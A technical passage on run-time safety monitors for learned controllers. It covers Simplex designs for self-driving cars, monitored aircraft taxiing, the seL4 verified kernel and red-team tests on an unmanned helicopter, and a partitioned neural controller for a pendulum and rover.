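Information can also flow from the network to the safety layer, which is more controversial. Bansal and colleagues note that safety standards for cars and aircraft prohibit a safety layer from relying on unverifiable machine-learning outputs. But the LiDAR detector cannot determine which lane an obstacle is in, so Perception Simplex may stop for a car parked safely in the next lane. The learned layer estimates where the lanes are, and the safety layer could use that estimate to decide how strongly to react.

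To decide when this is acceptable, Bansal and colleagues draw the software as a graph without loops. Each function is a node, and an arrow leads from one function to another that depends on it and can inherit its faults. The decision depends on where a learned function lies relative to the learned obstacle detector, which the safety layer monitors.

Bansal and colleagues allow the safety layer to use a function if no chain of arrows connects that function to the obstacle detector in either direction. They call such a function independent and give lane detection as an example. They exclude upstream functions, such as a program that prepares the detector's sensor data, because one fault there could make the network miss an obstacle and also corrupt the safety layer's check. They also exclude downstream functions, which depend on the detector's output, because an arrow back to the safety layer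 would create a loop that their analysis does not cover.

Their 2022 design already uses one downstream output, the planned path, to decide whether an obstacle poses a risk. This is easier to defend because the path is what the safety layer checks. If the path runs through a lorry that the network missed, the safety layer brakes, as long as the car follows the path.

The difference between the designs is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose that a lane-detection fault makes the planner fail with probability f₁ = 0.1 and that a missed obstacle does so with probability f₂ = 0.2. If both faults are present and propagate independently, the planner escapes only if neither fault has an effect, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The probability of failure is therefore

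f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ = 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.28.

In Perception Simplex, the safety detector blocks the obstacle fault, so the remaining fault probability is f₁ = 0.1. In Synergistic Simplex, the lane fault can also corrupt the safety detector. If this happens with probability f₃ = 0.5, the obstacle fault gets through with probability f₂f₃ = 0.1, and the total fault probability is f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ = 0.19.

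| Faults present | No safety layer | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane detection only | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Obstacle detection only | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

The theorem for independent functions concerns the second row. If lane detection is correct and only the obstacle detector fails, the probability of failure is zero in both designs. When an upstream function and the obstacle detector both fail, the probability is also zero in Perception Simplex. If the safety layer uses that upstream function, the probability rises to f₂f₃, or 0.1 with these numbers, and the design loses that guarantee.

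Bansal and colleagues acknowledge the extra risk when both detectors fail, but say that neither design's guarantee covers it. They compare lane detection to the brakes, which Perception Simplex also assumes are working, and argue that a car that cannot find its lane is unsafe anyway.

The comparison is only partly convincing. Manufacturers can test and certify brakes by established methods, but they cannot yet do this for a lane-detection network. Many lane errors are harmless by themselves. If the lane estimate is wrong for half a second on a straight road, the car may barely drift, but in Synergistic Simplex the same error could prevent it from braking for a lorry.

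### Sixty runs with a parked obstacle

Bansal and colleagues tested passing lane information from a driving network, TransFuser++, to the safety layer in CARLA, a driving simulator. The safety layer braked for obstacles the network had missed in the car's own lane, released the throttle for those in an adjacent lane, and ignored the rest. The simulated road had no other traffic, the weather was clear, and the LiDAR scanned twice a second.

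The experiment imitated a missed obstacle by recording the network's driving commands on an empty road and replaying them with an obstacle present. Each design was tested in ten runs with the obstacle in the car's lane and ten with it in a neighbouring lane. A run ended if the car came to a full stop after emergency braking.

| Design | Obstacle in own lane: collisions | Obstacle in own lane: completed | Neighbouring lane: collisions | Neighbouring lane: completed | Average time when completed |
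|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.53 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.30 s |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane information only | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.14 s |

The car finished much more often with lane information. It was not noticeably faster, although the Perception Simplex time comes from a single run. The network alone was faster partly because it exceeded the safe speed.

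The ten runs that test collision avoidance are too few to measure safety. If each were an independent trial, ten successes would still be compatible with a true collision rate of about 26%, so the case for safety depends on the theorem. The runs also could not test the theorem's main assumption, because the replayed commands imitated a missed obstacle while lane detection worked normally.

TransFuser++ cannot accept external constraints, so Bansal and colleagues tested the second attempt in another simulator, nuPlan, with a planner that can. The car completed 29 of 39 runs (74%) with an undetected obstacle in its lane. Success depended on the planner starting a lane change before the car entered the braking zone. Bansal and colleagues do not report collisions for these runs, or how often the same planner would have finished without the safety layer's information. No experiment combined both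 directions of communication.

### When lanes and obstacles share a cause

In the graph, a function can count as independent of the obstacle detector even if the two share a camera. Arrows run from the camera to both lane detection and obstacle detection, but no chain of arrows leads from one detector to the other. Bansal and colleagues recognise that both detectors use the same sensor data but still treat them as independent. Their evaluation assumes that no sensor fails and that lane detection is correct.

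Low sun could violate this assumption without breaking the camera. Suppose glare hides a parked lorry from the network and shifts the network's lane estimate by two metres. The LiDAR detector finds the lorry, but the safety layer places it in the neighbouring lane and only releases the throttle, whereas Perception Simplex would have braked.

The extra risk depends on how often the two faults coincide. Suppose each occurs in one scan in 1,000. If they are independent, both occur in one scan in a million. If half of the obstacle faults come from glare that always causes a lane-detection fault too, both occur in about one scan in 2,000, which is 500 times as often. With the probabilities above, using lane information adds 0.09 to the chance of failure when both faults are present in either case, so the extra risk also grows by a factor of 500.

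A shared backbone causes the same problem inside the software. The backbone is the part of a network that turns raw images into features, which several outputs can use. A fault there could make the obstacle detector miss something and also affect the lane estimate that the safety layer uses. Bansal and colleagues prohibit the safety layer from using the backbone's output directly, because the backbone is upstream of the obstacle detector, but the same fault could still reach the safety layer through the lane estimate. They state that lane and obstacle detection are independent in TransFuser++, though their definition of independence does not exclude a shared backbone.

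If one processor runs both detectors, an overload can delay their outputs together. A car travelling at 15 metres per second around a bend with a radius of 100 metres moves about 1.1 metres sideways from its original heading in one second. A one-second-old lane estimate could therefore place an obstacle in the wrong lane. The 2022 design assumes that data always arrives on time. A safety layer that uses lane estimates would at least need to check their age and treat every obstacle as in the car's lane when the estimate is too old.

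The network and the safety detector also share the LiDAR. TransFuser++ uses both camera and LiDAR data, so a LiDAR that stops detecting objects without signaling a fault could affect the network and the detector together, as bad sensor data has affected several systems at once in an airliner.

A safer design would let the lane estimate add braking but never reduce it. A wrong estimate could then cause an unnecessary stop but not prevent a necessary one. However, this restriction would remove the benefit seen in the experiment, which came entirely from braking less.

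### Several monitors on a taxiing aircraft

In a demonstration with a taxiing aircraft, Collins Aerospace used a safety check that did not take the learned output as an input. Boeing's experimental system used a neural network to estimate the position of the runway's centreline from camera images and steer the aircraft along it. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) searched for failures in a flight simulator and found conditions in which the aircraft strayed from the centreline or left the runway, so the network needed supervision.

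Collins worked with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota under Assured Autonomy, a DARPA research programme. Their system estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline in three other ways:

- The GPS monitor adds up the velocity measured by satellite navigation, and is the preferred source.
- The vision monitor finds the painted line with conventional edge and pattern detection.
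- The inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations when neither of the others is available.

A selector continually chooses the estimate with the highest confidence. Another component predicts whether the aircraft would stay on the runway and commands normal speed, a slower speed or a halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, which avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway. Collins generated both components from formal specifications, along with proofs that the components meet those specifications.

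A fourth monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the network's training data. The system uses the result to decide when the aircraft may resume after slowing or stopping. If this monitor is wrong, the aircraft may resume too early, but the system can stop it again based on the position estimates.

The three position monitors use different methods, but they are not fully independent. An error of 0.05 metres per second in the GPS velocity adds up to 3 metres after a minute, and an acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared adds up to 18 metres. To limit this drift, the vision monitor resets the GPS position, and the inertial monitor starts from the best estimate of the other two. If the vision monitor mistook a seam in the concrete for the centreline, the reset could pass the error to the GPS monitor and from there to the inertial one. Like the network, the vision monitor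 depends on camera images, so glare could affect both.

Collins Aerospace tested the system with networks it had deliberately trained badly. One was trained only on morning images and had to steer at four in the afternoon, and another was trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. The monitors intervened in both cases, and Collins reports that they kept the aircraft safe. It does not report the number of runs, the largest deviation from the centreline or the number of unnecessary stops, so the tests demonstrate the mechanism but do not measure its reliability.

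DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes tests in a simulator and on a small aircraft that combined the work of Collins, the University of California, Berkeley, and the company SGT. The aircraft steered around an obstacle on its route and stopped when the camera image became noisy or obscured. DARPA does not say which team's software produced each result.

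Collins could check the network without using its output because a runway has a fixed position recorded in a database. No database lists every parked lorry, so a car's safety layer has to detect obstacles itself. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, expects vision networks to remain difficult to certify for the most critical functions.

Cofer also describes a later demonstration in which a neural network planned how to avoid another aircraft. A monitor predicted the outcomes of the network's plan and a backup plan, then chose one. The tests included a deliberately defective network. The other aircraft's position came from its own radio broadcasts, so a wrong broadcast could cause the monitor to classify either plan as safe when it was unsafe.

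## A verified kernel on an unmanned helicopter

When weight or cost rules out the separate hardware that System-Level Simplex uses, the monitor and the learned controller must share a processor, and the kernel must keep them isolated. The kernel is the part of an operating system with full control of the hardware, so a bug in it can break the isolation between programs.

Between 2012 and 2017, a DARPA programme put seL4, a small kernel with mathematical proofs of its correctness, on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter and had professional hackers attack the system. The kernel confined ordinary camera and data-recording software rather than a neural network. But a kernel restricts a program's access to memory and devices in the same way whatever the program computes, so the results also apply to a learned controller.

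### Separate machines on one processor

The separation kernel dates from 1981, when Rushby proposed, in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, designing a secure system as if its parts ran on separate computers. The kernel's only purpose is to let these imaginary computers share a single processor. Each part, or partition, should behave like its own machine, connected to the others only by channels the designer has declared.

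Suppose a learned controller and its monitor run on separate computers, and the controller sends commands to the monitor over a cable. The controller can send any numbers, but it cannot change the monitor's altitude limit or stop the monitor's processor. A separation kernel should provide the same protection when both programs run on one chip.

Rushby and Randell (1983) distinguish separation from mediation, which means controlling what passes between the separated components. They criticise earlier systems for using one security kernel to do both. In a run-time assurance system, the kernel provides the separation and the monitor provides the mediation. The kernel needs no code for altitudes or elevators, so it can be small enough to verify.

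### Memory, devices and messages

The oldest of seL4's mechanisms is the page table, which most operating systems also use. Each time a program accesses memory, the processor uses the program's page table to translate the address into a physical one. The table typically maps memory in blocks of 4 kilobytes. If the learned controller's table has no entry for the block that holds the monitor's altitude limit, the controller cannot read or change that limit. An attempt causes a fault, which returns control to the kernel. Entries can also be read-only, so the monitor could share sensor data without letting the learned controller alter the data.

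seL4 controls everything else, including the page tables, with capabilities. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (2018) describes a capability as a reference to an object in the kernel, such as a thread or a block of memory, combined with a set of rights to it. Programs cannot forge capabilities because the kernel stores them in its own memory. A program can only give the kernel a number, such as "slot 7", which refers to a position in that program's own list. If the designers never gave the learned controller a capability to the monitor's thread, no number it supplies can refer to that thread. On an ordinary Linux computer, by contrast, an administrator can stop any program. When Linux runs inside a partition on seL4, its administrator controls only that partition.

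Many devices appear to software as memory addresses, so a page table can assign them to a partition. Devices that use direct memory access are harder to confine because they write to physical memory without going through the processor's page tables. According to Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017), a malicious driver could make such a device overwrite the kernel, and an outside attacker could do the same through a complex network card. The remedy is a second translation unit, usually called an IOMMU, which applies page tables to devices.

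Partitions exchange messages through kernel objects called endpoints. A thread with a capability to send to an endpoint can message a thread with a capability to receive from it. A fault can still spread through a permitted channel. If the monitor waits for the learned controller to reply with a command, a controller that never replies stops the monitor without touching its memory. Rockwell Collins recognised this problem in the calls between its components and developed an alternative in which a small intermediary holds a queue. The sender leaves a message in the queue, and the receiver gets a notification and collects the message, so neither has to wait for the other. For each intermediary, a tool also generated a proof that the queue adds and removes messages correctly.

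The mechanisms protect a system only if they are configured correctly. The software on the aircraft's mission computer involves tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, and one wrong capability could open an unintended channel. The engineers therefore described the system as a diagram of components and connections. A tool called CAmkES generated the capabilities from the diagram, along with a proof that they allow the same connections as the diagram.

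### Dividing processor time

The learned controller can still occupy the processor when the monitor needs it. ARINC 653, an avionics standard for running several applications on one computer, prevents this with a fixed schedule. The schedule divides a repeating period, the major frame, into windows, each assigned to one partition. When a window ends, the kernel switches to the next partition, even if the current program has not finished.

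Suppose the monitor's partition runs for 2 ms in every 10 ms. An endless loop in the learned controller cannot take any of that time, but a request that arrives just as the monitor's window closes waits 8 ms for the next one. If a request needs 1.5 ms of work and arrives with 1 ms of the window left, the monitor finishes it 9.5 ms after it arrives. The Little Bird's original flight-control program ran 50 times a second, so an 8 ms wait would take 40% of one of its cycles. Splitting the monitor's time into two evenly spaced 1 ms windows would halve the longest wait to 4 ms, but the processor would spend more time switching between partitions.

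The order of the windows also affects the delay between the learned controller and the actuators. Suppose that in each 10 ms frame the learned controller has 5 ms, the monitor has 2 ms, and the software that sends commands to the actuators has 2 ms. If they run in that order, a command ready at 5 ms passes the monitor by 7 ms and reaches the actuators by 9 ms. In the reverse order, the learned controller runs last, from 4 to 9 ms. A command ready at 9 ms waits until 12 ms for the monitor's next window, then until 20 ms for the actuator software's next window, and reaches the actuators by 22 ms. The delay grows from 4 to 13 ms, although every partition has the same processor time as before.

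Fixed windows also waste processor time, because when a partition has nothing to do, the rest of its window goes unused. A newer version of seL4, with mixed-criticality extensions, uses budgets instead. A thread might have a budget of 2 ms in every 10 ms, and its priority determines when it runs. A high-priority monitor could then start as soon as a request arrived, if it had budget left.

Guaranteeing that the monitor's calculation fits into 2 ms requires a bound on its worst-case execution time, which neither windows nor budgets provide. This bound is harder to find because partitions still share caches and memory and can slow each other down through them.

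The kernel itself causes some delay because seL4 runs with interrupts turned off. If the learned controller has just made a call to the kernel, an urgent interrupt for the monitor has to wait. According to Rockwell Collins, most calls take a few microseconds or less. The few long ones pause at set points to check for waiting interrupts. If one is waiting, the kernel stops the call, handles the interrupt and restarts the call later. A bound on the longest uninterrupted stretch therefore also bounds how long one partition can delay another in this way.

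### What the proofs establish

The central theorem about seL4 is functional correctness. The seL4 developers specified what each kernel call does, then proved that the kernel's C code behaves only as the specification allows. The theorem rules out classes of common errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer. For some processors, a further proof covers the binary code that the machine runs, so a compiler bug cannot invalidate the result. The program Isabelle/HOL checks the main proofs step by step.

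Verifying the kernel took a lot of work for such a small program. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) report in *The HACMS program* that the kernel is about 10,000 lines of C and its proof about 480,000 lines. Designing and writing the kernel took two person-years, proving it correct took 11, and improving the proof tools took another nine. At that ratio, nobody is likely to prove all of Linux correct, which is another reason to keep everything unnecessary out of the kernel.

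A kernel could match its specification and still be insecure if the specification were bad. Further proofs therefore establish properties of the specification itself:

- Integrity means that a component cannot change any data unless the system's access policy allows it. If the learned controller's only authority over the monitor is to send it messages, then it can affect the monitor's message buffer and wake its thread, but nothing else in the monitor.
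- Authority confinement means that no component can ever gain more authority than the policy gives it, whatever sequence of calls it makes.
- Confidentiality means that a component cannot learn anything about another without permission.

Integrity is the most important of these properties for confining a learned controller, because it prevents unauthorized changes to the monitor's limits and the backup's code. Confidentiality matters on an aircraft that takes orders by radio, since an attacker who can read its cryptographic keys can impersonate the ground station.

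### What they assume, and which kernels they cover

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* explains that a proof's assumptions are where faults can still occur. seL4's developers list assumptions about the assembly code, the boot code, the interface to the machine, the hardware and direct memory access. If the boot code set up a page table wrongly, for example, the theorems would start from a false premise. Rockwell Collins gives the example of Rowhammer, an attack that flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. The attack could change a page table even if the kernel's code is correct.

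The confidentiality theorem is narrower than the others. NICTA (2013), the Australian research centre that developed seL4, listed its restrictions as no direct memory access, no delivery of device interrupts, and no changes to the channels between partitions. A flight computer that reads sensors and a radio will normally break at least one. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, adds that the proof does not cover timing channels, through which one program can learn about another by measuring how long operations take.

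Each proof also applies only to one version of the kernel on one type of processor. About half the code differs between the ARM and x86 versions, so a proof for one does not carry over to the other. Andronick warned in a 2022 talk, *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, that someone who has downloaded seL4 does not necessarily have a verified kernel. The Little Bird is an example of this.

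| Mission computer or board | What the proofs covered | What they left out |
|---|---|---|
| HACMS quadcopter (ARM with virtualisation), 2017 | C code matches the specification | Integrity and confidentiality for this version; address translation for devices |
| Unmanned Little Bird (x86 with virtualisation), 2017 | For 64-bit x86, the detailed design matches the specification | The match between design and C code, still unfinished; address translation for devices |
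| Sabre Lite development board (ARM without virtualisation), 2026 | Correctness down to the binary, integrity, confidentiality and system initialisation | Boot; address translation for devices; floating-point support |

In 2017, the proofs for x86 processors were too weak to support Rockwell Collins's argument that attackers could no longer exploit software defects in the helicopter's kernel because it had been formally verified. The missing proof was later completed for 64-bit x86, but according to seL4's list of known caveats, it excludes the processor's virtualisation features and comes without security theorems. The Little Bird needed those features to run Linux in a partition, and Boeing had replaced the original processor to get them.

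The kernel version in the Sabre Lite entry does not support floating-point arithmetic, which neural networks usually use. An engineer who wanted all of that version's proofs would have to convert the network to integer arithmetic or emulate floating point in software, which is slow.

In May 2026, seL4's *Verified Configurations* still listed the proofs for the mixed-criticality extensions and the security proofs for 64-bit ARM as in progress. An engineer who wants the processor-time budgets that those extensions provide therefore has to use a kernel whose proofs are incomplete. The fully proved version instead has a fixed schedule of time slices, similar to ARINC 653 windows.

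Researchers have also calculated upper bounds on how long kernel calls take, but these apply to particular ARM processors. The published correctness proofs are for a kernel running on a single core. seL4 can run on several cores, but then two of them may change the kernel's data at once, which the original proof method does not allow for. The multicore kernel still appears to lack a finished proof.

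### Verified and certified

Certification is a decision by an authority or an accredited assessor that a product meets a standard, so even a complete proof would not make a kernel certified. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets proofs replace some of the required reviews and tests, but the applicant still has to meet all the objectives on the aircraft's actual hardware.

Most kernels with such approvals have no proof comparable to seL4's. Green Hills' INTEGRITY-178 and Wind River's VxWorks 653 have flown in aircraft with level A evidence, and the US Federal Aviation Administration has accepted LynxOS-178 as a reusable software component, which spares later applicants part of the work. The assessor TÜV Rheinland has certified a safety version of the QNX operating system to ASIL D, the highest level in the automotive standard ISO 26262. In 2008, an earlier version of INTEGRITY-178 also passed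 a US government security evaluation written for separation kernels.

For an applicant today, a certified kernel is usually the easier choice, because the authority already knows how to assess its evidence. A verified kernel's proofs are stronger evidence about the code itself, because the integrity theorem covers every sequence of calls that a faulty or hostile partition might make, while tests can try only a small fraction of them.

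### Rebuilding the Little Bird's software

The Little Bird is a 4,700-pound helicopter that can fly itself or carry a pilot. It has two main computers. The flight computer reads the sensors and moves the controls. The mission computer communicates with the ground station, manages the camera and passes navigation commands to the flight computer. Before the programme, the mission computer ran about 87,000 lines of C++ on Linux, with no barriers between the camera software and the software that handled flight commands.

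Engineers on the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme changed the mission computer in stages. They first moved all the old software, including Linux, into a single virtual machine on top of seL4. This let them take the software apart piece by piece, though it did not improve security, since everything was still in one partition. They then rewrote the flight-related part in Ivory, a language that prevents common memory errors, and ran it directly on seL4. They also added components to authenticate the ground station and to check which commands each station could give. The camera software and the data recorder stayed largely unchanged, each in its own Linux partition.

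seL4 did not run on the flight computer. There, Boeing kept VxWorks, a commercial operating system, and rewrote only part of the control software in Ivory. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues (2018), in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, accept this because the mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world. The consequence is that the software flying the helicopter depended on the mission computer to block attacks, and had no verified kernel of its own if one got through.

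The team developed its methods on a small quadcopter with a similar pair of computers. Its flight computer was a microcontroller without memory protection, so no kernel could have isolated the programs from each other. The team relied on Ivory instead to keep each program within its own memory. This approach works only for software that engineers can rewrite or check, so it is less suitable for a learned controller that depends on large existing libraries.

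### Six weeks with administrator rights

HACMS hired professional penetration testers, known as the red team, and first let them attack the original vehicles. Cofer and colleagues report that the team compromised the helicopter within an hour through configuration and memory errors in third-party components. DARPA says the testers then reached the flight-control computer, although Boeing's engineers had been confident that the system was immune. The testers could have crashed the helicopter or sent it wherever they liked.

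After the first rebuilding stages, the testers had six weeks to try again, with access to the source code and design documents. Fisher and colleagues report that the testers also received administrator rights in the Linux partition, so they could run any program there, like an attacker who had already broken into the camera software. They could disable the camera but could not escape the partition or disrupt the flight of either aircraft. Their final report listed no failures of isolation in the verified components.

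The testers deliberately looked for weaknesses, so they tested the software more harshly than a faulty neural network normally would. Their attack also partly makes up for the missing proofs, since it targeted the software that actually flew. But one team's six-week search cannot show that the software had no weaknesses, particularly in the parts of the x86 kernel that the proofs did not cover.

In February 2017, the helicopter flew with malware on board. A compromised maintenance device had infected the data recorder, and the malware tried to reach the camera. It had succeeded on the old software, but now it could not leave the recorder's partition. In a similar quadcopter demonstration two months later, attackers overloaded the Linux partition until it crashed. The radio link and flight functions kept working, and the operator restarted the partition within seconds. The kernel had evidently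 kept enough processor time for the other components, but a successful demonstration gives less assurance than a bound on how late their commands could be.

The exercise left out several kinds of failure:

- The testers could not tamper with the aircraft physically, and the programme assumed that the hardware worked correctly.
- Radio jamming was out of scope, because no software on the aircraft can prevent it.
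- A safety pilot was on board during the helicopter's demonstration flights and could override the computers.
- The new software that detects whether the helicopter is on the ground ran only in simulation. Fisher and colleagues write that seL4 protected it, but Rockwell Collins describes it as part of the flight computer's software, which ran on VxWorks.

### A permitted message with a dangerous target

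The 2017 flight also included a fault that seL4 could not stop. In one mode, the Little Bird circles the point its camera is aimed at. Boeing's engineers modified the camera software to report a false point, on a mountain just outside the area where the helicopter was allowed to fly. The camera software had permission to send target positions, and the message had the correct format, so the kernel correctly delivered it.

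A separate component, the geofence, kept the helicopter inside a rectangular area. It compared the helicopter's position and velocity with the area's boundaries and commanded the helicopter to loiter when it was about to cross one. In run-time assurance terms, the geofence was the monitor and loitering was the backup manoeuvre. The kernel prevented the camera software from changing the boundaries or disabling the check.

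seL4 would also have delivered a learned controller's command for a steep descent. The Little Bird's geofence would not have reacted to it either, as long as the helicopter stayed inside the rectangle, because the fence had only two dimensions and no minimum height.

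## A neural network and its backup on one chip

On the Little Bird, seL4 confined a camera and a data recorder, and no neural network gave flight commands. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Federico Nesti and colleagues combine this kind of partitioning with Simplex switching. A neural controller runs under Linux in one partition of a chip, and its monitor and backup controller run in another. The team built the design for a balancing pendulum and a small rover, and described the same experiments in a September 2025 preprint and a March 2026 journal article.

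CLARE, a hypervisor that runs directly on the hardware, creates the partitions by dividing cores, memory and devices according to a fixed configuration. Its maker, Accelerat, is a spin-off of the Sant'Anna School of Advanced Studies in Pisa, where the team works, and three of the authors own shares in the company. Nesti and colleagues prefer one chip to two computers because a second computer would add size, weight and power consumption, which are limited in small robots.

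### From the encoders to the motor

In a Furuta pendulum, a motor swings a horizontal arm, and a rod turns freely at the arm's end. The controller must move the arm to keep the rod balanced upright. The state consists of four numbers: the angles of the arm and the rod, and their rates of change.

The chip, an AMD Zynq UltraScale+, has four main processor cores and an FPGA. CLARE gives three cores and 2 gigabytes of memory to Linux, which runs the network. The safe partition has one core, 256 megabytes and a small real-time operating system called Erika3. One control cycle works as follows:

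1. Two encoders measure the angles, and a circuit on the FPGA reads them 16,000 times a second.
2. Every 4 milliseconds, a control task in the safe partition collects the readings, works out the state and writes it to a port, through which the partitions exchange messages.
3. A Linux program keeps checking this port. When a new state arrives, the program runs the network on it and writes the resulting motor command to a second port.
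4. The control task computes the backup's command and reads the network's command from the second port.
5. Every 2 milliseconds, the monitor, a separate task with a higher priority, checks whether the backup could still recover the pendulum and whether the network's command is fresh.
6. The control task sends the selected controller's command to a timer that sets the motor's voltage.

Linux has no access to the encoders or the motor. As long as the hypervisor works correctly, even an attacker with full control of Linux could only write numbers to the second port. The network's fastest response took 289 microseconds, while the control task's steps take a few microseconds each. The command that the control task reads is therefore probably the network's response to the state from the previous cycle.

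The freshness check is necessary because a port keeps its latest message, so the last command stays there if Linux crashes. That command may have been right for a rod leaning left, but a tenth of a second later the rod may be leaning right, and the command would push it over. Nesti and colleagues do not say how old a command may be before the monitor rejects it.

### Leaving at 1 and returning at 0.1

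The monitor uses the ellipsoid from the original Simplex design to check whether the pendulum is recoverable. It computes an index, *x*ᵀP*x*, that is 0 when the rod is upright and at rest and 1 on the ellipsoid's boundary. The backup takes over when the index reaches 1, and the network regains control only when the index falls below 0.1.

As in Neural Simplex, the stricter threshold for returning keeps the two controllers from switching back and forth near the boundary. Since the index is quadratic, a value of 0.1 corresponds to about 32% of the distance from the centre to the boundary. In four dimensions, the region in which the network can regain control has 1% of the ellipsoid's volume. Nesti and colleagues chose 0.1 by experiment. A higher value would give the network more time in control but leave a smaller margin for its next error.

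In one run, a strong push disturbed the pendulum and the network drove the state toward instability. The backup took over and steadied the rod, and then the network resumed control. The network had trained in a simulator with small pushes, and each training episode ended when the rod leaned 20 degrees from vertical, so it had little chance to learn how to recover from a strong one.

The monitor checks only the current state, although Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires predicting one step ahead, as the classical switching rule does. They left out the prediction because time and computing resources were limited, the ellipsoid is much smaller than the true recoverable set, and no bad command carried the pendulum beyond recovery in their experiments.

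The paper's measurements are hard to reconcile with a lack of time. Computing the index for four state variables takes about 20 multiplications, and the slowest computation took 0.4 microseconds. Predicting the next state with a linear model also takes about 20 multiplications, so it should take about as long. A nonlinear model would be slower, but even if it took a hundred times as long, it would use only about 40 of the 2,000 microseconds between checks.

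The ellipsoid's small size is a better reason to expect the backup to recover. Nesti and colleagues sampled states on its boundary in simulation and varied the pendulum's parameters by 5%, and the backup recovered from every state they sampled. But they do not report how far beyond the boundary the backup can still recover, and that distance has to cover all the movement before the switch.

The switch could take up to 8 milliseconds if the monitor uses the control task's last measurement and runs first when both tasks are due. If the pendulum crosses the boundary just after a measurement, the control task measures the new state 4 milliseconds later. The monitor reads that measurement 2 milliseconds later, and the control task applies the backup's command 2 milliseconds after that. If the deviation from upright doubles every 0.1 seconds, the index rises by about 12% in those 8 milliseconds,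 and a harmful command would make it rise faster. A designer could avoid the prediction by lowering the upper threshold enough to cover the largest possible rise. Nesti and colleagues also suggest lowering the threshold, but only if sampling finds unrecoverable states inside the ellipsoid.

### A late network and a late monitor

Nesti and colleagues timed the parts of the control cycle over 10,000 samples. Every operation in the table except the last runs in the safe partition.

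| Operation | Shortest (microseconds) | Longest (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Read the sensors | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Write the state for the network | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| Read the network's command | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| Compute the index | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Run the logic that selects the controller | 0.1 | 3.1 |
| Complete the path through the network and back | 289 | 3,976 |

The network's slowest answer arrived 24 microseconds before the end of the 4,000-microsecond period and took almost 14 times as long as the fastest. Linux and machine-learning software are built for high average speed, and their occasional delays can be long. The longest times for the five safe-side operations total only 13 microseconds. The table omits the backup's calculation, which only multiplies four errors by fixed numbers, and the write to the motor, but both should also be quick.

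If the network misses its deadline, the monitor detects no new command and switches to the backup. The rod stays up, and the system loses only the network's better performance. Nesti and colleagues do not compare the two controllers, so the size of that loss is unknown. They acknowledge that balancing a pendulum does not require a neural network.

A late monitor is dangerous because it leaves the network in control unchecked. If the deviation again doubles every 0.1 seconds, a delay of 50 milliseconds lets the index double from 1 to 2, and the backup may then be unable to recover. A late control task is just as dangerous because the motor keeps running at the last voltage.

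For the safe partition, a designer therefore needs worst-case execution times, which can be longer than any measured time. At one sample per control cycle, 10,000 samples cover 40 seconds. If the samples are independent, a run without a missed deadline shows with 95% confidence only that fewer than 3 outputs in 10,000 are late, which at 250 outputs a second still allows a late one about every 13 seconds. The pendulum can tolerate this because the backup covers each miss.

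The monitor runs 500 times a second, so the same calculation would allow it to be late about every 7 seconds. It is very unlikely to be late that often, because its work takes a few microseconds of each 2,000-microsecond period. But proving a bound would require analysing the code and the hardware, including the delays that Linux can cause through shared memory.

### A rover with Linux on both sides

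The second experiment used an AgileX Scout Mini, a small four-wheeled rover that had to drive about 20 metres along a corridor with two turns. Its chip belongs to the same family, but the safe partition needed two cores, which left two for the neural network. CLARE assigned the LiDAR and motors to the safe partition, and the camera and internet connection to the other.

The safe partition reduces each LiDAR scan to three distances, one straight ahead and one 45 degrees to each side, and sends them to the network. The network, trained by reinforcement learning in a simulated corridor, outputs a speed and a turn rate. The camera only detects a printed code that marks the end of the course. The monitor uses the same three distances as the network, so if the LiDAR overestimated the distance to a wall, both would rely on the wrong value. Nesti and colleagues recommend a separate check for sensor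 faults but did not build one.

Three zones replace the ellipsoid. The safe partition limits the rover's speed to 1.5 metres per second in the outer zone and 1 metre per second in the middle zone. In the inner zone it stops the rover, and a person has to acknowledge the stop before the network can drive again. The team chose the two speed limits by experiment because the rover slid a lot on the corridor's slippery floor. They then commanded it to drive at a wall at close to its top speed of about 3 metres per second, and judged that the zones gave it enough room to brake. A more slippery floor would require larger zones.

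In normal operation, the network can command at most 1 metre per second, so neither speed cap affects it and the only override is a stop. In a sample run, the rover reached the end of the course without an override. To test a sudden obstacle, the team threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover. The safe partition ordered a stop within 100 milliseconds of detecting the box. The LiDAR completes ten scans a second, so a box that lands just after a scan can go undetected for 100 milliseconds before that. At 1 metre per second, the rover could therefore travel 20 centimetres before the stop command, and then further while braking.

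The weakness of this version is the software in the safe partition. It ran Ubuntu Linux, without internet access or unnecessary services, because Linux drivers for the LiDAR and motors were readily available. It also ran precompiled vendor drivers and ROS 2, a widely used collection of robot software. Nesti and colleagues report that ROS 2 sometimes behaved unexpectedly, probably because its code is so complex. A monitor that depends on all this software is far from the small, verifiable component that the certification bargain requires. Both partitions also ran the same version of Ubuntu, so a single bug, triggered for example by a particular clock value, could stop the network, the monitor and the backup together. The hypervisor would not have prevented this common-cause failure, because no partition would have interfered with another.

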